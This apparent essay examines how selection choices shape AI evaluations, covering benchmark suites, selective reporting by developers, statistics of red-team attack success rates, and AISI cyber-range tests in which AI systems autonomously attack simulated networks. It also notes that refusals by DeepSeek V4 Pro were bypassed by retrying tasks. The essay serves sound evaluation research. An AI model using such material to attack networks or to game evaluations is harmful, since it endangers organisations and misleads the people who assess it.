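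DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed much less about individual scores. According to *Model Drop*, a newsletter, DeepSeek reported 90.1% for V4 on GPQA-Diamond. CAISI got 90% when it reproduced the result to check that it was running the system properly. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 80.6% and CAISI 74%, but CAISI says its scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the harness. DeepSeek also published some unflattering results, such as V4's 57.9% on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge on which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6%.

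Most of the disagreement is therefore about which tasks should count. CAISI says V4 did worse on benchmarks missing from DeepSeek's report, naming ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI keeps PortBench private, and ARC Prize shares the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles CAISI used with only a few outside parties. One explanation is that DeepSeek tuned V4 to well-known public benchmarks, so its scores on them exaggerated its ability.

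CAISI's results for GPT-5.4 mini suggest a less suspicious explanation for V4's lower score on PortBench, which may be better than SWE-bench Verified at separating the strongest systems from the rest. V4 would then score lower there because it is weaker than its SWE-bench Verified score suggests. GPT-5.4 mini scored close to V4 on all three benchmarks: 73% against V4's 74% on SWE-bench Verified, 41% against 44% on PortBench, and 32% each on CTF-Archive-Diamond. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81% on SWE-bench Verified and 78% on PortBench. These results don't rule out that DeepSeek tuned V4 to public tests, since OpenAI might also have tuned GPT-5.4 mini to them. To separate the explanations, CAISI would need private tasks that closely resemble the public ones.

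### What fixing the suite in advance settles

CAISI says that it committed to its overall suite beforehand and did not pick benchmarks based on results. Picking them afterwards can show a large lead even when two systems are equally good. Suppose two systems have the same average score over 20 benchmarks, and the gap between them on any one benchmark varies with a standard deviation of 8 points, about the same spread as in the table. If an evaluator runs all 20 and publishes the five most favourable to one system, that system will appear to lead by about 10 points on average, whereas five benchmarks chosen in advance would show no lead on average.

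Pre-committing to a set of benchmarks doesn't rule out bias in choosing them. CAISI had already evaluated earlier DeepSeek systems, so it could have guessed which kinds of task V4 would find hard, though there is no evidence that it chose tasks for this reason. CAISI also says that it fixed the suite in advance, but not when it decided to weight the domains equally, which adds almost three points to V4's deficit in the table.

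Even with a fixed suite, an evaluator can choose which results to emphasize. CAISI contrasts its evaluation with DeepSeek's report in a two-panel chart. One panel shows benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, and the other, according to its caption, shows benchmarks from CAISI's suite on which V4 lags behind US systems. The mathematics contests, where V4 beat Opus 4.6, don't fit that description. The full table is in the same report, but a reader who looks only at the chart will think V4 did worse on CAISI's suite than it did.

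The suite had also changed by July. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 adds ExploitBench, in which systems write attacks on a web browser's JavaScript engine, and drops ARC-AGI-2 from the results table. CAISI may have had good reasons for both changes, but removing ARC-AGI-2 from the May table and weighting the four remaining domains equally would have cut V4's deficit from 7.7 points to 5.3.

The July report used the new suite to place GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025. On cyber tasks, it placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 from February. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall but about four months behind in cyber, so any lag given in months should state which capabilities it covers.

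Outsiders can't easily check whether PortBench is a fair test, because its tasks are kept secret to stop developers from training on them. CAISI said in May that it planned to publish an in-depth description. It is an American agency judging whether American companies are ahead of Chinese ones, which is a reason to look closely at its choices but not evidence that its results are wrong. Some of its findings favoured V4. It called V4 the most capable Chinese system it had tested, and found it cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

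For that finding about cost, CAISI excluded US systems that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini for comparison. It then compared costs on tasks that both systems had solved, leaving out PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 for technical reasons. V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. These figures exclude the cost of failed attempts, which a customer would also pay for.

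### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also puts systems on one scale, but it works from overall benchmark scores instead of individual answers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. The expected score of system m on benchmark b is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A steep slope means that scores climb quickly from near zero to near 100% as systems improve, so the benchmark is informative only over a short range of ability.

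Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the possible combinations, so they had to use the formula to compare many systems that were never tested on the same benchmark. According to Epoch AI, the index has since grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 systems. A system needs at least four scores to be included. The index values are meaningful only relative to one another, and Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

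Epoch AI works from overall scores, so it can include benchmarks whose answers to individual questions are not public. The way tasks are grouped into benchmarks can therefore also affect the result. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would in effect double the weight of its tasks. The index currently lists old and corrected versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks, so a system with scores on both may have its ability at those problems counted more heavily than Epoch AI would want.

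Ho and colleagues tested how much the choice of benchmarks matters by refitting the formula 100 times, each time dropping some benchmarks at random. With all the benchmarks, the leading systems improved by 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale. The median over the 100 trials was 0.54, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64, so the estimated speed of progress evidently doesn't depend on a few unusual benchmarks.

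Dropping benchmarks at random, however, keeps the mix of subjects roughly the same. Ho and colleagues say that their set probably leans towards fields such as mathematics and reasoning, and random selection from it can't correct that. The trials also concern the speed of progress, which is probably less sensitive to the mix than the ranking of rival systems is. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini systems did better than predicted and several Claude systems did worse. Replacing coding benchmarks with image benchmarks would probably move Google's systems up the ranking and Anthropic's down.

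Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers tune their systems to particular benchmarks or report scores strategically. They compared nine benchmarks on which at least one of eight leading developers had published a result with ten on which none had. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later to keep the two groups similar in difficulty. If developers were tuning or reporting strategically, systems should look more capable on the first group.

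They did, by an average of 0.12 units. Ho and colleagues then divided the benchmarks into random groups many times to see how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. It did 10% to 37% of the time, depending on which benchmark they used to fix the scale, so the result was not statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that developers don't do these things. At the rates of progress in the paper, 0.12 units is between two and three months of improvement at the frontier, which matters if the dispute is whether V4 is three months behind or eight. A comparison of 19 benchmarks could easily miss a real effect of that size, though it would probably have detected one worth a whole year of progress. The comparison also averages over all systems, so if one developer tuned heavily to a benchmark and the others ignored it, most of the effect would disappear.

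Epoch AI warns users of the index about both problems. It acknowledges that developers may publish only their better results, so it adds scores from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which are published even when they are poor. It also cites some evidence that open-weight systems, which anyone can download, tend to be tuned more aggressively to benchmarks. V4 is open-weight. If Epoch AI is right, indexes built on public benchmarks may understate how far such systems are behind.

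### What developers publish

A developer that publishes honest scores can still mislead readers through its choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with results from its own tests and found that most matched closely. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites a mismatch on another benchmark, MMLU, where Google reported 71.8% for a Gemini system and outside researchers got 65.2%. Outsiders can check a published score by rerunning the test, but this doesn't help with results that a developer keeps to itself.

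Agarwal and Jain (2026) ran into this problem in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* when they tried to work out how far Indian systems are behind the leaders. They collected the scores that developers had published by August 2026. The table compares the best score among four leading systems with that of Sarvam-105B, the Indian system with the widest range of published results.

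| Benchmark | Best of four leading systems | Sarvam-105B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | not reported | 90.6% |
| MATH-500 | not reported | 98.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 91.6% | 81.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.1% | 78.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7% | 11.2% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% | not reported |

Sarvam-105B looks excellent on MMLU and MATH-500, where the table lists no rival scores, and far behind on Humanity's Last Exam. The leading developers reasonably stopped reporting the two older tests because strong systems all score near the top. But when they drop a benchmark that others still use, readers can't compare the two groups on it. Sarvam AI does not appear to have hidden its weaknesses, since it published its 11.2% score on Humanity's Last Exam.

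Agarwal and Jain note that "not reported" can mean that a developer never ran the test, ran it but didn't publish the result, left it out for strategic reasons, or considered it irrelevant, and the public record doesn't show which. They found no standardised results in the fields they studied for nine of the 12 organisations that the Indian government supports, and they warn against reading this as a lack of ability.

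Developers use some of the same benchmarks. Wang and colleagues took part of their audit material from benchmarks in common use across five recent releases by Anthropic, OpenAI and three Chinese companies. Developers also build their own. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues mention that Anthropic promoted Claude Fable 5 with results from three outside benchmarks and from BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark it built itself. Such a benchmark may fill a real gap, but it gives the developer control over the tasks, the scoring and the decision to publish. Developers may also publish no results on some subjects. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as the strongest open system on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found that Z.ai had published no results on cyber abilities or safeguards.

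A developer can also select among versions of a system before anyone outside sees a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) drew attention to the private testing developers do before entering public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, for example, ranks systems by having members of the public choose between two anonymous answers. A developer might privately enter ten equally good versions of a system, each of which would beat a certain rival half the time. With 200 votes per version, the highest-scoring version will win about 55% of its votes on average, by chance alone. If the developer publishes only that result, the system will appear better than its rival, although more votes would show that the two are equal.

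The developer defends private testing as necessary for deciding which version to release. That is fair, and the testing does little harm if the chosen version is then scored only on new votes. The problem comes from using the same votes both to choose the version and to report how good it is.

Publishing results from different versions of a model side by side can also mislead readers. One version might score 80% on coding and 60% on mathematics, while another scores 60% and 80%. An announcement that gives the two 80% scores describes a system that no customer can use. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the team behind Llama 4 had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites his remark as evidence that companies manipulate benchmarks.

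Even the day of the test can affect a ranking. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues run the same simple tasks on many systems every day. Over two weeks in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 frequently swapped places at the top. A company that tested all three daily could truthfully report that any one of them came first by choosing which day's results to publish.

### Who pays for the tasks

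OpenAI used FrontierMath to promote its system o3 at the end of 2024. Readers of the announcement didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation. Branford and Kraft say that OpenAI and Epoch AI had agreed to keep their partnership quiet until o3's release, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* also describes the funding as secret.

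OpenAI had an advantage over its rivals on a test that was supposed to compare them, and readers who didn't know about it couldn't allow for it. Branford and Kraft have a strong objection here, but they go too far in concluding that the deal invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation. They don't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and someone had to pay the expert mathematicians. A written agreement, published before the scores, would have addressed much of the problem, though it wouldn't have removed OpenAI's advantage.

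Funding can also create a conflict of interest in research about benchmarks. Google DeepMind paid for the work by Ho and colleagues, and two of the five authors work there. The company is also one of the eight developers whose published benchmarks they used to look for tuning and strategic reporting. Ho and colleagues disclose this and have released their code, so readers can change the list of benchmarks and repeat the analysis.

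Branford and Kraft's main argument is that choosing benchmark tasks is an exercise of power, even when nobody behaves badly. Scores bring prestige, citations, customers and trust, so researchers build systems that will do well on the chosen tasks, and the tasks come to influence what kinds of AI exist. Kraft and two colleagues had earlier examined 20 question-answering benchmarks and found that several had too many questions about men and about Western places, and that elite Western institutions had created most of the popular ones. Improving a system's score on such a benchmark may make it better at answering some people's questions than others'.

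Branford and Kraft, drawing on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, call this a structural injustice, a harm that arises when many people follow normal and individually defensible practices. A small laboratory that wants attention has to compete on the tests that large companies report, even if it built its system for something else. Much of this can be true even if the scores are accurate. A benchmark of American legal questions may measure knowledge of American law accurately. The complaint is that a high score on it attracts attention that an equally good score on Kenyan law would not.

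The cost of running a benchmark also affects who can check a published result. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite research estimating that the cost of benchmarking leading systems rises between threefold and eighteenfold each year. One study of nine systems on nine benchmarks cost about $40,000 to run once. Their own daily benchmark costs less than $50 per complete run, which a newspaper or a consumer group could afford. They kept the cost down by using short everyday tasks with fixed answers, so the benchmark provides little evidence of whether a system could spend a week repairing payroll software.

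## What a red-team result represents

Red teams invent new attempts as they go along, so what their results support depends on how they searched.

Suppose a bank's customer-service system must never reveal one customer's address to another. A red team makes 500 attempts to get an address out of it, and 10 succeed. The bank fixes the fault, the team repeats the same 500 attempts, and none succeeds. Someone at the bank might now make three claims that need very different evidence: that the old system could reveal an address, that it did so 2% of the time, and that the new system never does.

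A single genuine success proves that the old system could reveal an address, however many attempts failed before it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this use of red teaming a type of "existence proof" in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Red teaming can also find failures that nobody had thought to look for.

The 2% rate is harder to defend. A team that finds a weakness will naturally try variations on it. If nine of the 10 successes are small variations on the first, the rate mostly reflects how long the team kept trying them. To estimate how often the system fails, the bank has to define a population of attempts, such as those a certain kind of fraudster would make, and sample from it.

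The claim that the new system never reveals an address needs the most support. Even if the 500 attempts were a random sample, a system with a small failure rate could have survived them by luck. With a failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

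For 500 attempts this is 0.6%, or about 60 leaks in every 10,000 attempts. The bank's position is worse than that, because its engineers may have used those same 500 attempts to fix the system. To claim that the failure no longer happens, the bank would have to argue that the team searched at least as hard as a real attacker would, and that it searched widely, including for weaknesses unlike the one it found.

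### What an attack success rate estimates

The attack success rate is the share of red-team attempts judged to have succeeded. Researchers and developers often use it to claim that one system is safer than another. Chouldechova and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, argue that the evidence often doesn't support such claims. They treat an observed rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial is an estimate for patients outside the trial. Three choices fix what that probability is:

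- The success criteria. The bank must decide, for example, whether revealing only a postcode counts.
- The distribution of goals. Attackers may want addresses, account balances or something merely embarrassing, in some proportion.
- The conditions of attack. These include what the attacker knows about the system, what resources the attacker has and how many attempts are allowed.

Together these choices make up what Chouldechova and colleagues call a probabilistic threat model. Two rates are comparable if the choices behind them match closely enough and both red teams validly measured what they set out to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some red-team studies make comparisons much like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, which no medical researcher would do.

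The mix of goals a red team chooses can greatly change the success rate it reports, even when the system is the same. Suppose attempts to get a customer's address succeed 5% of the time, and attempts to make the system insult a rival bank succeed 40% of the time. A red team that divides its attempts evenly between the two goals will report 22.5%, while a team that devotes 90% of its attempts to addresses will report 8.5%. A reader who assumed the two figures came from different systems would think one was nearly three times as safe.

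The mix can even reverse a comparison between systems. A second system that fails more often on both types, at 7% and 50%, would score 11.3% with the 90/10 mix and look safer than the first system does with the even mix. Identity thieves care only about addresses, so neither average describes the risk they pose. Publishing the rate for each type would avoid the problem.

### How many attempts count as one

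Studies also differ in how many tries they allow for each goal. If each try has a 2% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

This applies the pass@k rule from ordinary benchmarks to attacks. The 64% figure is more relevant to a persistent attacker who faces no penalty for failed attempts, and the 2% figure to an attacker who gets locked out after one suspicious request.

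An evaluator can't work out one figure from the other without knowing how the successes are spread over the goals. The table compares two invented systems, each tested on 100 goals.

| System | One try per goal | 50 tries per goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of failing on every goal | 2% | 64% |
| Always fails on 2 goals, never on the other 98 | 2% | 2% |

Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect in a real system. As they changed its settings, the success rate for single tries stayed at about 20% over most of the range, but the share of goals reached at least once in 49 tries rose.

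They also re-examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for a rival method on the same system. For each goal, the study generated 392 responses with its own method and picked the most promising one, but it generated only one response with the rival. Even if each response had only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of the 392 would be harmful 98% of the time. The study's method may still be better, but these two rates are not evidence that it is.

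### Who decides that an attack worked

Even if two studies define success identically, they may measure it differently. Red teams that make thousands of attempts usually have another AI system judge the responses, and the judge makes mistakes. If α is the true success rate, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

$$\text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes.

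Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half the attacks on each of two systems succeed, but the judge reports success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, but recognises 90% and wrongly counts 30% on the second. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is about 80% on both systems.

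Judging errors matter most when real successes are rare. If the true success rate is 1%, a judge that recognises 90% of successes and counts 5% of failures as successes will report a rate of nearly 6%, and about 85% of the successes it reports will be false. People can correct this with fairly little effort by checking the reported successes by hand, but they will still not find the successes the judge missed.

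Judges can disagree enough to change a ranking. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a simple rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

The goals may also be a poor sample of harm. One large study tested 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. It reported attack success rates above 80% for political requests to two OpenAI systems and treated this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 10 political requests and found that answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A system that answers harmless questions would get a bad safety score on such a test.

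### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Red teams also test whether a system could help with something seriously harmful, such as an attack on a company's network. Evaluators can't carry out the real attack, so they write tasks that stand for steps in a threat model. The choice of tasks therefore depends on the threat model. If it starts with a criminal already inside the network, evaluators won't test whether the system can break in.

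The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network attack called "The Last Ones". The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and a full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control of it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

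In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI system to finish the 32-step simulation, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It finished in three of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It had also succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, which test hacking skills separately, but the simulation adds the difficulty of stringing steps together. A system with a 96% chance of completing each of 32 steps and no retries would finish only about 27% of the time.

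AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can, without human help, attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access. Three successes support this claim well, since it is only that such attacks are possible. The simulation has no staff who watch for intruders and respond, no software that blocks or detects attacks, and no penalty for setting off an alert, all of which a real company may have. Mythos Preview could therefore do things that would alert a security team and still finish. If each of the 32 steps carried a 10% risk of detection, and detection ended the attack, a system that would otherwise always finish would do so about 3% of the time.

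Three in 10 is much weaker as a rate, because with so few attempts the true rate on this network could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished in six of 10 attempts. The rate also depends on how much computing AISI paid for, since the systems were still getting further when they reached the spending limit. AISI would need to test on many networks to estimate anything like generalized accuracy.

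A low success rate would not be very reassuring if attackers could try again after failing. They could usually afford to, since a full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost AISI roughly $85. The obstacle would be that the first failure might alert the company, a risk the simulation leaves out because it has nobody to alert.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Leading AI systems outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and of planning and troubleshooting experiments. These tests only require a system to answer questions that an expert wrote, but people often read the scores as a sign that the systems could help a novice carry out dangerous laboratory work. The novice would still have to ask the right questions, understand the answers and do the work by hand.

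Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helped people do laboratory work. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI systems. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that modelled parts of a procedure with both beneficial and harmful uses. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

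The trial's preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the trial didn't detect any benefit from AI, but its result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

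The interval is so wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. People with AI tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish. When the researchers pooled the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the fact because so few people had completed the tasks. The interval includes no effect, but it makes a very large average benefit unlikely for these novices and these systems.

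Hong and colleagues suggest why the written tests might have led people to expect more. The questions contain technical terms that a novice may not know, and an expert can spot a wrong answer that a novice would follow. Some of the skills may also be easier to learn by watching, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system. But the participants may not have used the systems as well as they could have. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse.

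The trial provides much better evidence of what novices could do with AI in mid-2025 than a written test does. It is weak evidence about trained biologists, who might get more out of the same answers, and about later systems. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test whether novices could obtain them, which is part of the threat model. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

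### When failing a test is evidence of safety

A developer who argues that a system is safe because it failed certain tasks needs two premises, that the tasks are easier than causing the real harm and that the system attempted them at full strength. Similarly, we can infer that someone who fails to swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, because one length is easier, but only if the swimmer was trying and wasn't weighed down by heavy clothes.

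It is hard to be sure that one task is easier than another. In AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", the aim is to attack industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview didn't finish it because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way, so AISI says the result doesn't necessarily show that it is bad at attacking industrial equipment. A criminal who could already get past the office computers might have found it useful for the rest. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in three of 10 attempts.

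An evaluator's opinion of what is difficult can also be wrong. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and devices, which Irregular had sorted beforehand by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
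| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Some of this may be chance. But these results would contradict any argument by GPT-5.6 Sol's developer that a system which fails most easy challenges must be even worse at hard ones.

A safety argument would rest on results like the zeros in the bottom row. Irregular concludes only that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", which describes the test result and doesn't claim that Astra is incapable of such attacks. The post doesn't give the number of Elite challenges. No successes in 10 challenges would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, and no successes in 100 with a rate of up to about 3%.

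Testing at full strength means giving the system a good harness, a large budget and as many tries as an attacker would have, and checking that it isn't just refusing. Evaluators sometimes have good reasons not to do this. AISI limits each attempt at its shorter hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare systems over several years, whereas it allows 100 million in the simulated networks. It acknowledges that the lower limit understates what the systems can do. This does little harm if the aim is to follow a trend, but a failure under the lower limit is poor evidence that a system is safe.

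Refusals are sometimes easier to deal with. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by repeating those tasks a few times. Such refusals offer little protection in a system that anyone can download and retrain.

### What passing a test leaves open

The easier a task is than the real harm, the stronger the evidence that a system which fails it can't cause that harm, and the weaker the evidence that a system which passes it can. AISI therefore needed a harder simulation than The Last Ones once systems could finish it. It spent five months building "Zero Energy", which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both systems had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest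 cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

These results rule out one explanation that The Last Ones left open, that systems could only find weaknesses someone had planted for them. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several of AISI's own caveats. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. One standard protection was off for technical reasons. The network was also small, had no real users and didn't use cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that would normally stop the two systems from helping with an attack.

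The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This makes sense as a description of the systems' abilities, since a better harness, a larger budget or a human helper might get more out of them. But it does not give a minimum success rate against real companies, which might have defenders. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. An organisation with old software and nobody watching its network may be easier to break into than the test network was.

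AISI also tested a somewhat different threat model from the one it had planned. A mistake in the network's setup let the AI systems reach internal services from the start, without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. The systems still had no passwords, and what they did next is evidence of what an intruder with that access could do, but it doesn't show that they could have gained the access themselves. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting positions outside and inside the network separately.

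## What an evaluation report should say about selection

An evaluation report should include a fact about selection if readers would be likely to reach a false conclusion without it. For example, if AISI had not mentioned the mistake in Zero Energy's setup, readers might have concluded that the two systems had broken into the network from outside. Applying this rule to the choices in the earlier sections gives ten disclosures.

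1. The intended claim and use. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that 90% accuracy may be enough for a system whose work a person checks but too low for one that works alone. A firm that doesn't know which use the evaluator had in mind could rely on the score for the wrong one.
2. The target population. If the report says "short, self-contained Python functions", readers are less likely to apply the score to all of programming. For a dangerous-capability test, the population comes from the threat model.
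3. The source of the tasks and the way the builders sampled them. Readers who see "72%, plus or minus 6" need to know whether anybody drew the tasks at random. If nobody did, the margin may say little about tasks outside the benchmark.
4. The filters, including any AI systems that the builders used for filtering. If readers don't know that the builders kept only questions that one system had failed, they may take that system's low score for a lack of ability.
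5. The tasks dropped, and why. The Princeton researchers tested how well AI agents could predict their own failures on a customer-service benchmark. Almost every agent did better once the researchers left out tasks with known grading errors. Someone comparing an old result with a new one could mistake such a change for progress.
6. The benchmarks run but not reported. Five good results look the same whether the developer ran five benchmarks or 20.
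7. The weights. Readers who know them can see how much one subject contributes to an average, and can recalculate it for their own purposes.
8. Who chose the tasks, who paid for them and who saw them in advance. Readers of OpenAI's o3 announcement, for example, didn't know that the company had paid for FrontierMath.
9. Whether the choices came before the results. Readers can't otherwise tell whether the evaluator picked the benchmarks for their results. CAISI says that it committed to its suite in advance.
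10. The known gaps. A hospital might assume that a medical benchmark includes questions about children simply because the report doesn't mention leaving them out.

If a report gives the result for each task, readers can apply other weights, remove tasks they consider faulty, or look up how the system did on tasks involving calendar dates. But they can't tell from these results which benchmarks the developer ran and didn't report, or when it chose the ones it published.

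### How the builders of SPEC CPU documented their choices

Computer companies have been choosing shared benchmarks for more than three decades. SPEC CPU measures processor speed by timing real programs, such as a chess engine and a weather model. A consortium called SPEC maintains it, and the committee that picks the programs includes employees of Intel, AMD, IBM and other rivals. Each company has a reason to prefer programs that run well on its own chips.

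*SPEC CPU* (Madhav, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the committee built the latest version of the suite. A public search from February 2020 to March 2023 brought in 33 candidates, of which 29 reached the selection stage and 24 entered the suite. The committee also published its grounds for exclusion. It rejected programs that did different amounts of work on different machines, came from the same field as another program, or spent much of their time reading and writing files. It scrutinised programs that seemed to favour one member's chips, and often excluded them.

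Madhav and colleagues even name some of the rejected candidates.

| Candidate | Why the committee left it out |
|---|---|
| llama.cpp and whisper.cpp, which run AI systems on ordinary processors | Without their chip-specific code, both spent 95% of their time in one inefficient loop, unlike the versions people use |
| 7-Zip and Brotli, which compress files | They behaved much like two other compression programs that the committee kept |
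| HiGHS, which solves optimisation problems | Only a trivial problem would have guaranteed equal work on every machine |
| The NASA Parallel Benchmarks | They are over three decades old, and SPEC prefers software that somebody still maintains |

The first row helps anyone buying a processor to run AI systems, because it shows why the suite may be a poor guide. The committee requires code that works on every type of chip. That rule kept out most everyday encryption software and two widely used audio and video formats, because they depend on code written for particular chips. The suite therefore tends to miss the software that gains most from a chip's special features. A reader who saw only the list of included programs could easily overlook this pattern.

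The account has limits as a model for AI benchmarks. Madhav and colleagues say they added the concrete examples because reviewers asked for them, and they leave at least one rejected program unnamed. Most of them also work for companies that design or sell computer hardware. Rivalry between those companies guards against choices that favour one of them, but not against choices that suit them all. If AI developers formed a similar committee, each could object to tasks that helped a competitor, but all would gain from tasks that made AI systems in general look good, so customers and independent researchers would need a say too.

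SPEC can also give its programs to users, since a processor doesn't memorise answers. A company can tune its hardware or compiler (the software that translates programs for a chip) to one program in the suite, which is the nearest equivalent to training on the test. The committee guards against this by running many programs on several inputs, so that tuning for one of them has little effect on the total. AI benchmark builders can copy the documented search and the published reasons, but they may have to keep the tasks secret.

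### What existing guidance covers

After reviewing 445 benchmark papers, Bean and colleagues wrote eight checklists for people who build benchmarks. They recommend publishing the completed checklist as an appendix and explaining every skipped item. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), is for anyone who reports an evaluation. The table shows to what extent each source asks for the ten disclosures.

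| Disclosure | Bean and colleagues | ISED |
|---|---|---|
| Intended claim and use | Yes | Yes |
| Target population | Yes | Partly, as the contexts of use |
| Source and sampling | Yes | Partly, as a description of the dataset |
| Filters and filtering systems | No | No |
| Tasks dropped, and why | Only for changes to a reused dataset | No |
| Benchmarks run but not reported | No | No |
| Weights | No | Only as part of how a measure is calculated |
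| Who chose, paid and had access | No | Partly, as conflicts of interest |
| Whether choices preceded results | No | No |
| Known gaps | Yes | Yes |

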